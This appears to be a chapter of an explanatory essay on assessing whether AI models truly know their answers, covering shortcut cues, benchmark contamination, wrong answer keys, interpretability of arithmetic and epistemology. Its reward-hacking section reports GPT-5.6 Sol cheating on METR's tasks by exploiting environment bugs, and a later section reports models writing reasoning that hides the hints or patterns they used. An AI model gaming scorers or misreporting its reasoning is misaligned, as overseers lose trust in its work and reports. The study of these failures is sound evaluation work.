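These programs get the same score on the usual test, but the last test separates them completely. A program that uses both the bird and the background would score in between. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar conflict, a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin texture, which standard networks called an elephant.

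Editing can itself cause errors, because a gull pasted onto a field may have odd edges or lighting. The assessor should also paste gulls onto new pictures of water. If the program fails on those too, the editing is probably the cause. The random patches in the X-ray study served the same purpose.

Researchers can also find shortcuts in text tasks by changing the test conditions. Geirhos and colleagues describe a test in which the language model BERT had to choose the right line of argument. Relying on the word "not" alone was enough to score above chance, and when researchers removed such cues from the dataset, BERT's performance fell to chance.

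All these tests depend on somebody thinking of the right cue to change. If an assessor changes only the background of the images, a program that relies on a photographer's watermark will pass. Saliency maps can suggest cues to test, and so can a close look at how the data was collected.

### Removing what the answer should depend on

Another test removes part of the input that the system should need. Pfungst did this with Hans. Von Osten thought the horse could hear questions that people said only in their heads, so Pfungst stopped asking the questions even silently, and Hans answered just as well. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that could write a plausible caption without being given the picture, or answer questions about a film without being given the film.

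For the bakery problem, the assessor can delete the question about trays and rolls and leave only the options 33, 63, 27 and 117. A model that guesses at random will pick the correct answer, 27, a quarter of the time. If a model is right much more often than that over many problems, it must be inferring the answers from the options or their positions, or recognising the options from its training text.

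With questions about medical images, the assessor removes the image and keeps the text. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions about X-rays right, and still gets 60% right without the X-rays. If it can answer a share x of the questions from the text and guesses the rest, then

x + 0.25(1 − x) = 0.60,

so x is about 0.47. The text gives away nearly half the answers, and the original 80% greatly overstates how well the model reads X-rays.

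A model that answers correctly without the X-rays may still use them when it has them. If the text describes a 70-year-old smoker who is coughing up blood, a doctor might correctly guess lung cancer without an image, but would still look at one if it were available. To find out whether the model uses the image, the assessor can keep the text and substitute an X-ray from a patient with a different diagnosis. A model that repeats its first answer is evidently relying on the text. A clinician has to check that the new image makes sense with the text and that only one answer is right.

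The assessor should also let the model answer that the image is missing. If the instructions force it to choose an option, its guess isn't evidence of a false belief. It would be more worrying if the model described a shadow on the lung when nobody had attached an X-ray.

### Reaching the score without doing the task

An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in a series of steps, can sometimes get full marks without doing what the task's designers wanted. This is called *reward hacking*, and the shortcut is a feature of the scoring. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose.

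Reward hacking, a form of cheating, made it very hard for the nonprofit METR (2026) to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using disallowed strategies, to get a better result. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR was trying to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

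| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Each interval is also based on one way of counting, so it doesn't include the uncertainty about which way is right.

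Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can satisfy the scorer, which doesn't help much if someone wants working software. Discarding attempts that involve cheating left METR with no data for several of the longer tasks. METR's standard method counts these attempts as failures. This is the best choice for deciding whether the model did the work, although a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it properly. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat.

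Someone who cheats can still know the answer. A pupil who finds the teacher's answer sheet and reads that 27 rolls are left may well know that 27 is right, because answer sheets are usually reliable, but she hasn't shown that she can subtract. If an agent gets a faulty program past the scorer, however, the claim that the program works is false, so nobody can know it.

One robustness test for agents is to check their finished work in a way the original scorer didn't. For example, an assessor could run a program the agent wrote on new cases, or have people use it for its intended purpose. Work that does what the task required should also pass these checks, but work that only satisfied the original scorer probably won't.

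### Which changes of condition count

Almost any system will fail if conditions change enough, so an assessor needs a way to decide which failures matter. Vandenburgh argues that a system needs to withstand only the changes we expect in use. Grote and colleagues describe a similar definition of robustness, which covers only changes that are reasonable to expect in the context. On that definition, how much accuracy a system may lose depends on how serious its errors are.

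Vandenburgh's most controversial claim is that knowledge doesn't require resistance to all *adversarial inputs*, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a program go wrong. Changing one pixel is sometimes enough to change a program's classification of an image. Vandenburgh argues that people can't resist all such tricks either. Someone could paint a mule to look like a zebra and fool most visitors to a zoo, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know they are looking at a zebra. Vandenburgh makes an exception for places where attacks are likely and nobody can secure the inputs, such as social media.

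This is persuasive as a claim about safety, but adversarial inputs can also show how a program works. Geirhos and colleagues say that if an attack changes a program's answer without changing the meaning of the input, something like shortcut learning may be going on. This matters even in a hospital where no one would attack the program, because a cue the program relies on might change anyway, for example when the hospital buys a new scanner.

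The evidence from adversarial inputs isn't conclusive either. According to Grote and colleagues, the most common explanation is that networks use features of the data that people can't perceive but that do help predict the answer. A program could use a faint pattern that the disease itself causes, and an attacker could still exploit it.

A more serious difficulty for Vandenburgh is that people are bad at predicting which changes will happen or matter. DeGrave and colleagues are experts on this problem, and they were wrong about the Spanish images. Safety also depends on what could easily happen, whether or not anyone expects it, as with the fake barns that Henry didn't expect. An assessor who tests only for expected changes may therefore pass a system whose answers are unsafe.

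Using a system can also change the conditions. If job applicants find out that a hiring program favours certain words, they will put those words in their applications, and the words will stop being evidence of anything. Grote and colleagues call this *performativity*. Developers can't detect it in data they collected beforehand, so an assessor has to ask who would gain by changing the inputs and test the system again once people have had time to adapt.

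Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a good test should be hard for most current models. This rule helps researchers improve models, but it is a poor way to judge one answer, because the hardest conditions may be very unlike those in which anyone will use the system. For a hospital's X-ray program, the assessor should start with different scanners, patient positions and mixes of patients. The assessor should also test doctored images if someone has a reason to alter them, for example if an insurer pays patients whenever the program finds a disease.

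## Checking whether the model had already seen the answer

The model's training data may include a solution to the bakery problem from a homework website. When training data includes test questions or their answers, this is called *contamination*. Finding contamination shows that a model could have recalled an answer, but it doesn't settle whether the model did, or whether a model can still know an answer it recalled.

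### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the training data for the question. Search programs usually look for an *n-gram*, a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The sentence "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls" has 13 words, so a search for that 13-gram would find every exact copy but miss a version that wrote "six" instead of "6".

The check in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) sampled only two 13-grams from each field of a test item, so it would have missed reworded or reformatted copies, as the paper acknowledges. Translation also hides copies. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) points out that people can transform a test item in countless ways, so no search for particular wording can find every copy.

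Even when a search finds a match, the matching text may not include the answer. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched very large collections of text for benchmark questions. Most of the contaminated items appeared with their correct answers, but some appeared without them, and other documents resembled a question only superficially. If a page has the bakery question but no answer, the model can't have got the 27 from that page.

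Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders often search the web for the test questions instead. *BenchMarker* (2026) enters each question and its answer into a search engine, then uses a language model to check whether the results contain the same item. It doesn't count pages that contain only the relevant knowledge, such as an article that mentions Austria's capital, because a model can legitimately learn the fact there without seeing the test question. But a web search can't confirm that a page was in the training data, or find one that has since been deleted.

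*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* proposes a test that needs no search. The assessor replaces the wrong options with correct answers to other questions in the benchmark. The bakery problem might offer 27, 350, 1,200 and 8,000, which should make the problem easier, since a baker with 72 rolls can't have 350 left. A model that has memorised the benchmark may still choose wrongly, because all four numbers were correct answers in the material it memorised. The test works poorly for a model that scores 98%, because its score has almost no room to rise.

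### Asking the model to finish the question

Another method is to show the model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can supply the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3.1.

One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7, with working. Given the same words, Llama continued with a different question.

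The table shows how often two of the models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
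| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |

When given only 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It could hardly have calculated so many answers with 40% of each question missing, so it had almost certainly memorised many of the problems and their solutions.

Both models completed the text of some AIME 2025 problems when given the first 80%, although the competition took place after the models were released. They probably guessed the endings, since competition problems often finish with a stock phrase such as "Find m + n". An assessor should therefore cut the question off early and compare the result with that of a model that can't have been trained on the question.

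A model that can't complete the text of a question may still have been trained on it. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) found that statistical predictors of memorisation were almost perfect on heavily contaminated examples but did poorly when contamination was light.

A written explanation doesn't rule out recall either. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes a model that gave the right answer and a full explanation after researchers reduced the question to a few keywords. The keywords alone didn't state a solvable problem, so the model had probably recalled both the answer and the explanation.

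### Comparing old questions with new ones

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended, so assessors can compare its results on questions published before and after that date. When shown 60% of each problem's text, the Qwen model in the table completed 6 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

Comparing scores on old and new questions is harder because the new ones may be more difficult. Suppose a model gets 80% on last year's competition and 60% on this year's. An older model, trained before either competition, gets 50% and 45%. If the change in difficulty affects both models about equally, it accounts for 5 points of the first model's 20-point drop, and contamination might explain the other 15.

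Even that would be weak evidence if each competition had only 30 problems, because the standard error of the 20-point difference would be nearly 12 points. The dates can also be misleading, because a developer may add newer text in a later stage of training, and a "new" competition problem may be a copy of an old one.

### Writing a fresh test

Carefully matching a fresh test to the old one avoids much of the uncertainty about difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school maths problems. Its new test, GSM1k, contains 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from AI.

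The writers saw three GSM8K problems and had to write new ones that took a similar number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the problem if the answers differed. They also matched the size of the answers in the two tests.

People who tried to pick the one new problem from a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was no harder. Two language models trained on text from before GSM8K was published also did about equally well on both tests.

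In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, though the leading models showed little or no drop. Contamination had inflated some scores, but it couldn't explain most of the best models' success.

New test questions don't stay private. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first, but they had to send the questions to companies to test the companies' models, and they promised to publish it by June 2025. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem with a program that generates random sums of up to 20 steps. The program can always produce new questions, but they test only a narrow skill.

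### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real problems in 12 open-source projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The projects are public, so the original programmers' solutions are public too.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had all seen some of the tasks or solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question each model about each task over 15 turns. Gemini reproduced details of a task's description and solution, including exact line numbers, when given only the task's identification number.

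GPT-5 had the solutions, so it might have given details away in its questions. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the cases where the evidence of contamination was strongest. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how much of any score it explains.

OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, often because the hidden tests required details missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the information that Django had added it in about version 4.1.

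A model couldn't work out an arbitrary name from programming skill alone, so this is good evidence of exposure. But the name also appeared in Django's release notes, which any programmer could have read. GPT-5.2 may well have known a fact about Django without being able to solve the task from its description.

OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

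### Why exposure does not prove recall

A model that has seen a problem before may still be able to solve it from scratch. Phi-2 did 6% worse on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved over half of the new ones. The developers of the Llemma models found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet the models' GSM8K scores were hardly inflated.

Mistral's models, apart from the largest, generally did worse on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company would have removed GSM8K from only that model's training data. They think it more likely that the largest model had learned enough arithmetic not to need the memorised answers.

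Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have a larger drop in accuracy on GSM1k, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop assigned the text a fairly low probability. It had been trained using a second model that rated reasoning steps, which may have passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. A model could therefore benefit from a leaked test without having seen the questions.

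*Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025) sorted the questions in MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions, by whether a model could recite them. Each of three small models could recite about 6.5–7% of the 14,006 questions. The results challenged the assumption that memorising a question directly improves performance on it. Memorisation may not help because a model can store the words of a question without storing the correct answer.

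The Qwen models had evidently memorised much of MATH-500, but they could also do arithmetic. Earlier researchers had found that further training improved Qwen's score on MATH-500 even when they rewarded its answers at random. When Wu and colleagues repeated this on newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, which suggests that those rewards had raised the MATH-500 score by helping Qwen retrieve memorised answers. When they rewarded correct answers instead, Qwen improved steadily on the new problems and seemed better at them than Llama.

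For a particular problem, a variation test like the one by Liu and colleagues can help to show whether the model relies on recall.

### When a recalled answer can be knowledge

OpenAI compares contamination to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. That would make the exam unfair, but the students might still know the answers. Most adults remember that seven times eight is 56 without working it out, and we would still say they know it.

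Whether a remembered answer is knowledge depends largely on where it came from. A child who learned that 7 × 8 is 56 from a multiplication table used a source that also gets the neighbouring products right. A model that recalls Vienna as Austria's capital relies on text that would have named another city if the capital had been different. Both sources track the truth, so both answers have a good claim to be knowledge.

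Many children can recite the multiplication table before they understand multiplication, and we still tend to say that they know what seven times eight is. A critic could deny that the model knows the answer because training merely adjusted its weights without giving it understanding. The critic would then have to deny knowledge to those children as well, or explain why rote learning is good enough for them but not for a model.

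An answer key can also be a good source, as it was for the pupil who read the teacher's answer sheet. But if one in ten of the key's answers is wrong, a model that recalls the key can be right at most 90% of the time. What the model stored also matters, because a model that stored only "question 14: C" has learned which letter the answer sheet gives but nothing about rolls.

A model that recalls an answer, like a pupil with the answer sheet, hasn't shown that it can solve the problem. Mathematics and programming benchmarks are usually meant to measure that ability, so contamination can make a score useless for this purpose even if the model knows every answer.

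### Testing with wrong answer keys

An assessor could use mistakes in a published answer key to tell whether a model is recalling the key or solving the problem. Where the key is correct, both lead to the same answer. But suppose the key lists 57 for the bakery problem because of a typing error. A model that calculates correctly will answer 27 and lose the mark, while a model that recalls the key will answer 57.

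An assessor could collect many such errors and count how often a model repeats them. Some repeats would happen without recall, because people and models make some of the same mistakes. For example, a slip in borrowing turns 72 − 45 into 37. Models trained before the key came out can show how common such coincidences are. If those models give the key's wrong answer 5% of the time and the model under test gives it 30% of the time, then

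x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.30,

where x is the share of these answers that it recalls from the key. This gives about 26%.

A model that has seen the wrong key and still answers 27 is following its calculation when that conflicts with its memory of the key, as Nozick's rule for beliefs with two sources requires. A model that repeats the key's error doesn't know the answer to that question, because its answer is false. It may still know other answers it recalls from the key, if the key is mostly reliable.

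Corrected benchmarks such as MMLU-Redux and GSM8K-Platinum could supply the questions. This use is still a proposal, but two studies of other benchmarks provide related evidence.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys in the answers of 114 models. For each question, they estimated the probability that a model of ability θ would agree with the key:

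P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, c is the probability that very weak models agree with the key, and d is the same probability for very strong models. If the key is right, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel flagged a question if the models' answers fitted the curve better with d = 0, meaning that stronger models were less likely to agree with the key. According to a combined judgement by several strong models, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong keys.

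On benchmarks where a model has to choose the best response to a prompt, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the wrong answer keys that Land and Bikel detected, compared with 38% for similar models. The model may have seen the keys in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, but Land and Bikel can't tell which. Their method would also miss a wrong key that most strong models had memorised, because those models would agree with it.

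*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which a system chooses the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. Three professional lexicographers reviewed suspicious answers in the key, which led to 211 corrections. Claude Fable 5's score on the corrected items was about 75 percentage points higher under the new key than under the published one. If no answer counts as right under both keys, the model repeated the published error on at most one in eight of these items.

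That is encouraging, but the lexicographers saw only items where a panel of models built around GPT-5.5 had disagreed with the answer key. They would never have seen an error in the key that the panel repeated. Claude Fable 5 came out later and was not used to select the items, though it may have been trained on much of the same text.

The corrections barely helped several older systems, which had been trained on a separate collection of hand-labelled texts. When Philippov and colleagues used AI models to relabel that collection and retrained three of the systems on it, those systems' scores rose by several points, even on tests the relabelling hadn't changed. One of them, BEM, rose from 77.2% to 83.3% on one such test.

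The older systems had apparently learned mistakes like those in the key from other texts, without memorising the key. A model that repeats a key's error may therefore have learned the labellers' habits. Arbitrary slips, such as 57 for 27, are better evidence that it memorised the key, because a model is unlikely to learn them anywhere else.

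## Examining how the model computes the answer

A model that answers 27 when the baker sells 45 rolls, and 24 when he sells 48, is evidently doing more than reciting a stored answer. But it might reach both answers by an odd method, such as adding two to both the product and the number sold before subtracting. The additions cancel out, so no test of its answers could expose the method. *Interpretability*, the study of how networks produce their outputs, can reveal such methods and sometimes predict where a model will start giving wrong answers.

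### Reading internal activity and changing it

One method is probing. For the bakery problem, a researcher could train a probe, like the one that read the Othello board, to read from the network's activity how many rolls were baked. Even if the probe gives 72, the network could be picking the third option only because it usually does. Millière and Buckner therefore call this kind of evidence merely correlational.

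A *causal intervention* provides stronger evidence, because the researcher changes the activity and checks whether the answer changes too. Suppose the researcher runs a second problem with 7 trays, records the activity that represents 84 rolls, and copies it into the run with 6 trays. If the model uses that number, its answer should change from 27 to 39, although the prompt still mentions 6 trays. Researchers call this *patching*. They can also switch off part of the network, which they call *ablation*. In one study that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased information about singular and plural from models' activity. The models became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so they had been using that information.

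Interventions can mislead too. A network may have two ways of reaching an answer, so switching one off may leave the answer unchanged. An intervention can also put the network into a state that never arises in normal use.

### A small network that stops memorising

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues give a clear example of a network changing from recall to calculation. They trained a small network on *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after nine is two. Their version used 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 was 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

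The network soon got the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low and rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network added. It represents each number as a point on a circle, using the point's sine and cosine, and combines the points for a and b with a rule from school trigonometry:

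cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Here w is the angle the point moves round the circle when a number increases by one. For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. With a single slow wave, the next number would score almost as well as the right answer. The network avoids this by adding five waves, in which an increase of one moves the point 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks round a circle of 113. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

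Nanda and colleagues tested whether the wave patterns in the network's activity were just a by-product by removing them. Removing any one of the five waves made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five made it slightly better. They could then measure how much the network relied on the waves at each stage of training.

| Passes through the data | What changed inside the network | Results on new pairs |
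|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorised the training pairs | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It built up the waves | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It shed the memorised answers | Rapid improvement |

In the middle stage, the network's results hardly changed on either set of pairs. But removing the five waves increasingly harmed its answers on the training pairs, so it was gradually switching from recall to calculation on questions it already got right. Checking its answers to those questions could not have revealed the switch, and testing it on the new pairs revealed it only after the network had largely built the procedure. If recall from a good source can be knowledge, the network may have known that 100 + 20 is 7 from early on, before it learned to add.

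Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse one small network on one task, and their result may not apply to other networks that do the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led to quite different mechanisms.

Failing to find a tidy method is weak evidence that there isn't one. Networks that multiply on this kind of clock seemed to use a messy method until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed them with a more suitable mathematical tool. The networks turn multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. On a clock with 7 numbers, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, because 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 7. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents and get 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12.

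### How language models do sums

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and their methods look less orderly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models answer questions such as 226 − 68 without written working. A small share of the models' neurons, the individual units of a network, did most of the computation, and most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One neuron became active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more probable. Other neurons responded to other patterns, such as an even first number. The small effects of many such neurons added up to make 158 the most probable answer.

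Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which they say is neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation. To test this, they switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums that fitted the pattern, and generally fell less on other sums. However, they chose the categories of pattern themselves, and they warn that models that process numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

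In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found a similar mixture in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network puts the total at roughly 92, while another handles the last digits. According to an account of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, part of the network responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

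Both of the model's paths respond to the numbers in the question, and neither needs a stored answer to 36 + 59. Schools teach addition differently, but their method also relies on memorised facts, such as 6 + 9 = 15. So calling the model's method a "heuristic" is not in itself a reason to deny that the model can add.

Other researchers have found more orderly methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized language models add much as the small network does, using circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and converted 14 to February. It did not move six places round a circle of months, although a probe could read such a circle from its activity.

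Feucht and colleagues found evidence for this by patching. When they copied the relevant activity from a sum such as 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. Just 28 neurons did most of the adding, and switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The probe found the circle of months where the model read the word "August", but not where it did the addition, so a researcher relying on probing could easily have misidentified the model's method.

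Patching also showed that the model could add correctly and still give the wrong answer. For example, it gave the wrong month when asked which month is twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied its activity from questions like this into an addition problem, it produced the right sum (here, 30) 63% of the time. Someone who saw only the wrong month might have concluded that the model couldn't add, when often it could add but couldn't convert a sum like 30 to June.

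The waves and the heuristics may partly be two descriptions of the same mechanism. The 28 neurons fall into groups that work out the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on. A neuron that responds only to odd totals looks like a heuristic when considered alone, but it also does one step of an organised procedure. Whether to count the neurons' work as one process or many is a version of the generality problem. Nikankin and colleagues, however, think waves are only part of the mechanism.

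The evidence for the organised procedure is also incomplete. When Feucht and colleagues adjusted the waves directly, they had to make them ten times stronger than normal to change the model's answers. Goodfire, the company where several of them work, acknowledges in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that this leaves a gap. The models in these studies are also much smaller than today's leading ones, which may use other methods.

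An assessor can use even a partial account of the mechanism to decide what to test next. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models that struggle with addition look only one digit ahead when deciding whether to carry. In 147 + 255, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so whether the answer starts with 3 or 4 depends on the units, two digits away. The shortcut works fairly well for two numbers but fails when there are more numbers to add, where carrying is more complicated. A model that passes a test on pairs of numbers therefore needs another test with three or four.

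### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

A network can make very accurate predictions without using the theory that explains them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

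F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict these forces, expecting it to do well if it had already picked up the law. It did badly. When they looked for formulas that fitted its predictions in five samples of solar systems, they got five different ones, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison program that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led to the right law every time.

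They found something similar with Othello. A network that they retrained to reconstruct the board often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so the network had recovered enough of the position to choose a legal move. This makes the earlier success in reading the board with a probe less impressive, because a probe may be able to read several descriptions of a game from a network that uses only one of them.

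The network may still have known where the planets would be. Johannes Kepler predicted their positions from elliptical orbits long before Newton explained why the orbits were elliptical, and few people would deny that Kepler knew where to find Mars. Predicting forces was also a new task, and a network could do badly at it for reasons that have little to do with how it predicted positions.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame part of the failure on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate which were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. A probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from the activity of a network that could use the last 100 positions, and the gravitational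 force almost perfectly from one that could use only the last two.

The network with the ellipse made better predictions, so if we judge only by the answers, we might prefer the one with less of Newton's physics in it. Liu and colleagues suspect a network that calculates forces would cope better with very unfamiliar situations, but this is speculation. They also relied on probes, which can't show that either network used the quantities the probes found.

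### Whether the written working is the real method

A model's explanation of how it got its answer can be wrong, although asking for one would be much easier than examining the computation. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. This doesn't match the two paths they had found. Presumably the model had learned how people explain sums from its training text, but had learned to do sums in another way.

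People make the same mistake. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

The reasoning a model writes before it answers can also be misleading. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then often chose A wrongly in new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. A model that favoured the third option in the bakery problem could likewise write a plausible calculation to support it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

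The written working can still affect the answer, because each line becomes part of the input for the next. In a long calculation, the model may need the intermediate results. An assessor can check this by changing "6 × 12 = 72" to "6 × 12 = 82" and letting the model continue. If the answer changes from 27 to 37, the model is using the written product. If the answer stays at 27, the model may have ignored the written product or corrected the mistake. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests in 2023 and found that the effect of changing the working varied greatly between tasks.

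### The right mechanism or the right answers

Reliabilists and defenders of safety can treat all these findings as evidence about which answers a model would give in other circumstances. On this view, an untidy mechanism matters only if it could easily lead to errors. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that decides whether x is 1 by calculating z = x + 0.3xy and checking whether z is above 0.5. The irrelevant number y, which is always 0 or 1, affects z but never moves it across the threshold, so it causes no errors. Vandenburgh concludes that the model's answers are safe, and that finding an irrelevant feature inside a model is only defeasible evidence of a problem, meaning that further facts can overturn it.

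The formula is the same as z = x(1 + 0.3y), so y only changes the strength of the signal from x. If y could be −2, a true x of 1 would give a z of 0.4, and the model would wrongly answer 0. This matters for safety if y could easily take such a value. Anyone who saw the formula could ask whether it could, but tests in which y is always 0 or 1 would give no reason to ask.

Virtue epistemologists hold that a belief is knowledge only if it is true because of the knower's competence, so a good pattern of answers isn't enough. Ernest Sosa compares believing to archery. In his example, a skilled archer shoots well, but one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second blows it back onto the target. The arrow doesn't hit the target because of the archer's skill, even though the shot was skilful.

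The model that got 74 for 6 × 12 and miscopied 45 as 47 resembles this archer. It may usually calculate well, but its answer of 27 was right because two errors cancelled. Vandenburgh's model does better because it gets the right answer by responding to x, and y does no harm. A bag of heuristics could also be a competence, since many human skills probably consist of small habits that nobody could write down as a procedure. So the competence condition doesn't require a model to work as people do, or even to work neatly.

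A case from Duncan Pritchard supports the view that knowledge requires more than correct answers. A man reads the temperature from a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random, while a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches the reading. The man's beliefs are true and could not easily have been false, yet he doesn't seem to know the temperature. Similarly, a shop's chatbot could make up the number of chairs in stock while a worker added or removed chairs to match. Anyone who counted the chairs would find every answer correct. But the answers would not depend on the chairs, as they should, and many different mechanisms inside the chatbot could create that dependence.

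Requiring that the answer come from the knower's own competence may be too strict, though. Jennifer Lackey describes a visitor to Chicago who asks a passer-by for directions and gets good ones. The visitor now knows the way, but the passer-by deserves most of the credit. A model that recalls Vienna as Austria's capital likewise owes its success mainly to the people who wrote its training text. A virtue epistemologist can reply that a small contribution from the knower, such as storing and retrieving the right fact, is enough. But the theory differs less from reliabilism as the required contribution gets smaller.

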